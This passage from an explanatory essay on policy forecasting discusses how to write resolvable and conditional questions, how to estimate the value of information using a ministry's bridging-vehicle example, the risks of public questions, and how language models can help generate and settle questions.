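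A planner could replace the software trigger with a question that forecasters could start on immediately, such as "Will METR report a figure of 80 hours or more for a public model before 1 July 2027?" This question captures less than the original trigger, because a model that finishes half its long tasks may still be unable to run a project, and the laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

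Sarma and colleagues also explain that officials ignore forecasts because they can know an event has a 20% chance without knowing whether a particular policy would change that chance. The researchers recommend questions that compare policies, such as how the event's expected date would change under different levels of investment. Forecasters find such conditional questions hardest.

### Where the joint method can go wrong

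Forecasting questions that are easy to settle may miss what matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that organisers of the American intelligence tournaments favoured questions that were quick to write and resolve, at the expense of relevance to policy. The conditional trees study supports this criticism, since popular questions gave its forecasters almost no information about the outcome they cared about. The study instead starts from the outcome and asks experts what would change their minds about it.

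That answers the charge of irrelevance only if people know what would change their minds, because value of information depends on their own estimates of how they would react. In the ministry's example, the staff judged that an army planning only exercises or sabotage had a 10% chance of buying the bridging vehicles. If the army is modernising anyway, the figure might be 40%. A yes would then raise the chance of invasion to 16% instead of 34%, and the answer would be worth about 0.5 units instead of 3.9. If the staff kept using the 10% figure, the ministry would misread even a perfectly accurate forecast about the vehicles.

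McCaslin and colleagues suggest that, as their questions fall due from 2030, researchers could check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. This would test whether forecasters are consistent, but not whether they are right about what a sign means. Testing that would require many scenarios that have already run their course, with the questions recorded beforehand.

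Asking forecasting questions in public also carries risks. Page and colleagues noted that their method assumes forecasters act in good faith, since people who wanted a certain policy could skew their forecasts to favour it. If the ministry posted its question about bridging vehicles on an open platform, the neighbour would learn what the ministry was watching and know which purchases to hide or stage.

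The most obvious drawback is the labour, though it is shrinking. The conditional trees project ran from May 2022 to October 2023. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models for some of the drafting. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) goes further, describing programs that write questions and later settle them. Its instructions to a forecasting program include researching the question, forecasting smaller questions and combining the results. They also include a warning that sources can disagree, with a Ukrainian debt given as 1.84 billion hryvnias in one and 7 billion in another. Question writers therefore have to name the source that will decide the answer.

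Programs like that of Abdelwahed and colleagues can already generate the scenarios, and AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A small staff could therefore run most of the cycle in an afternoon and repeat it weekly. The staff would still have to judge how likely each indicator is to appear in each future, and should spend most of their time on that.

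The ministry can use the same arithmetic to decide whether the effort is worthwhile. If one unit of loss is €10 million, the bridging question is worth €39 million, or about €5.5 million if the army is modernising anyway. Either sum would pay for many interviews. For a decision worth a ten-thousandth as much, the ministry should skip the cluster and ask one well-informed officer.
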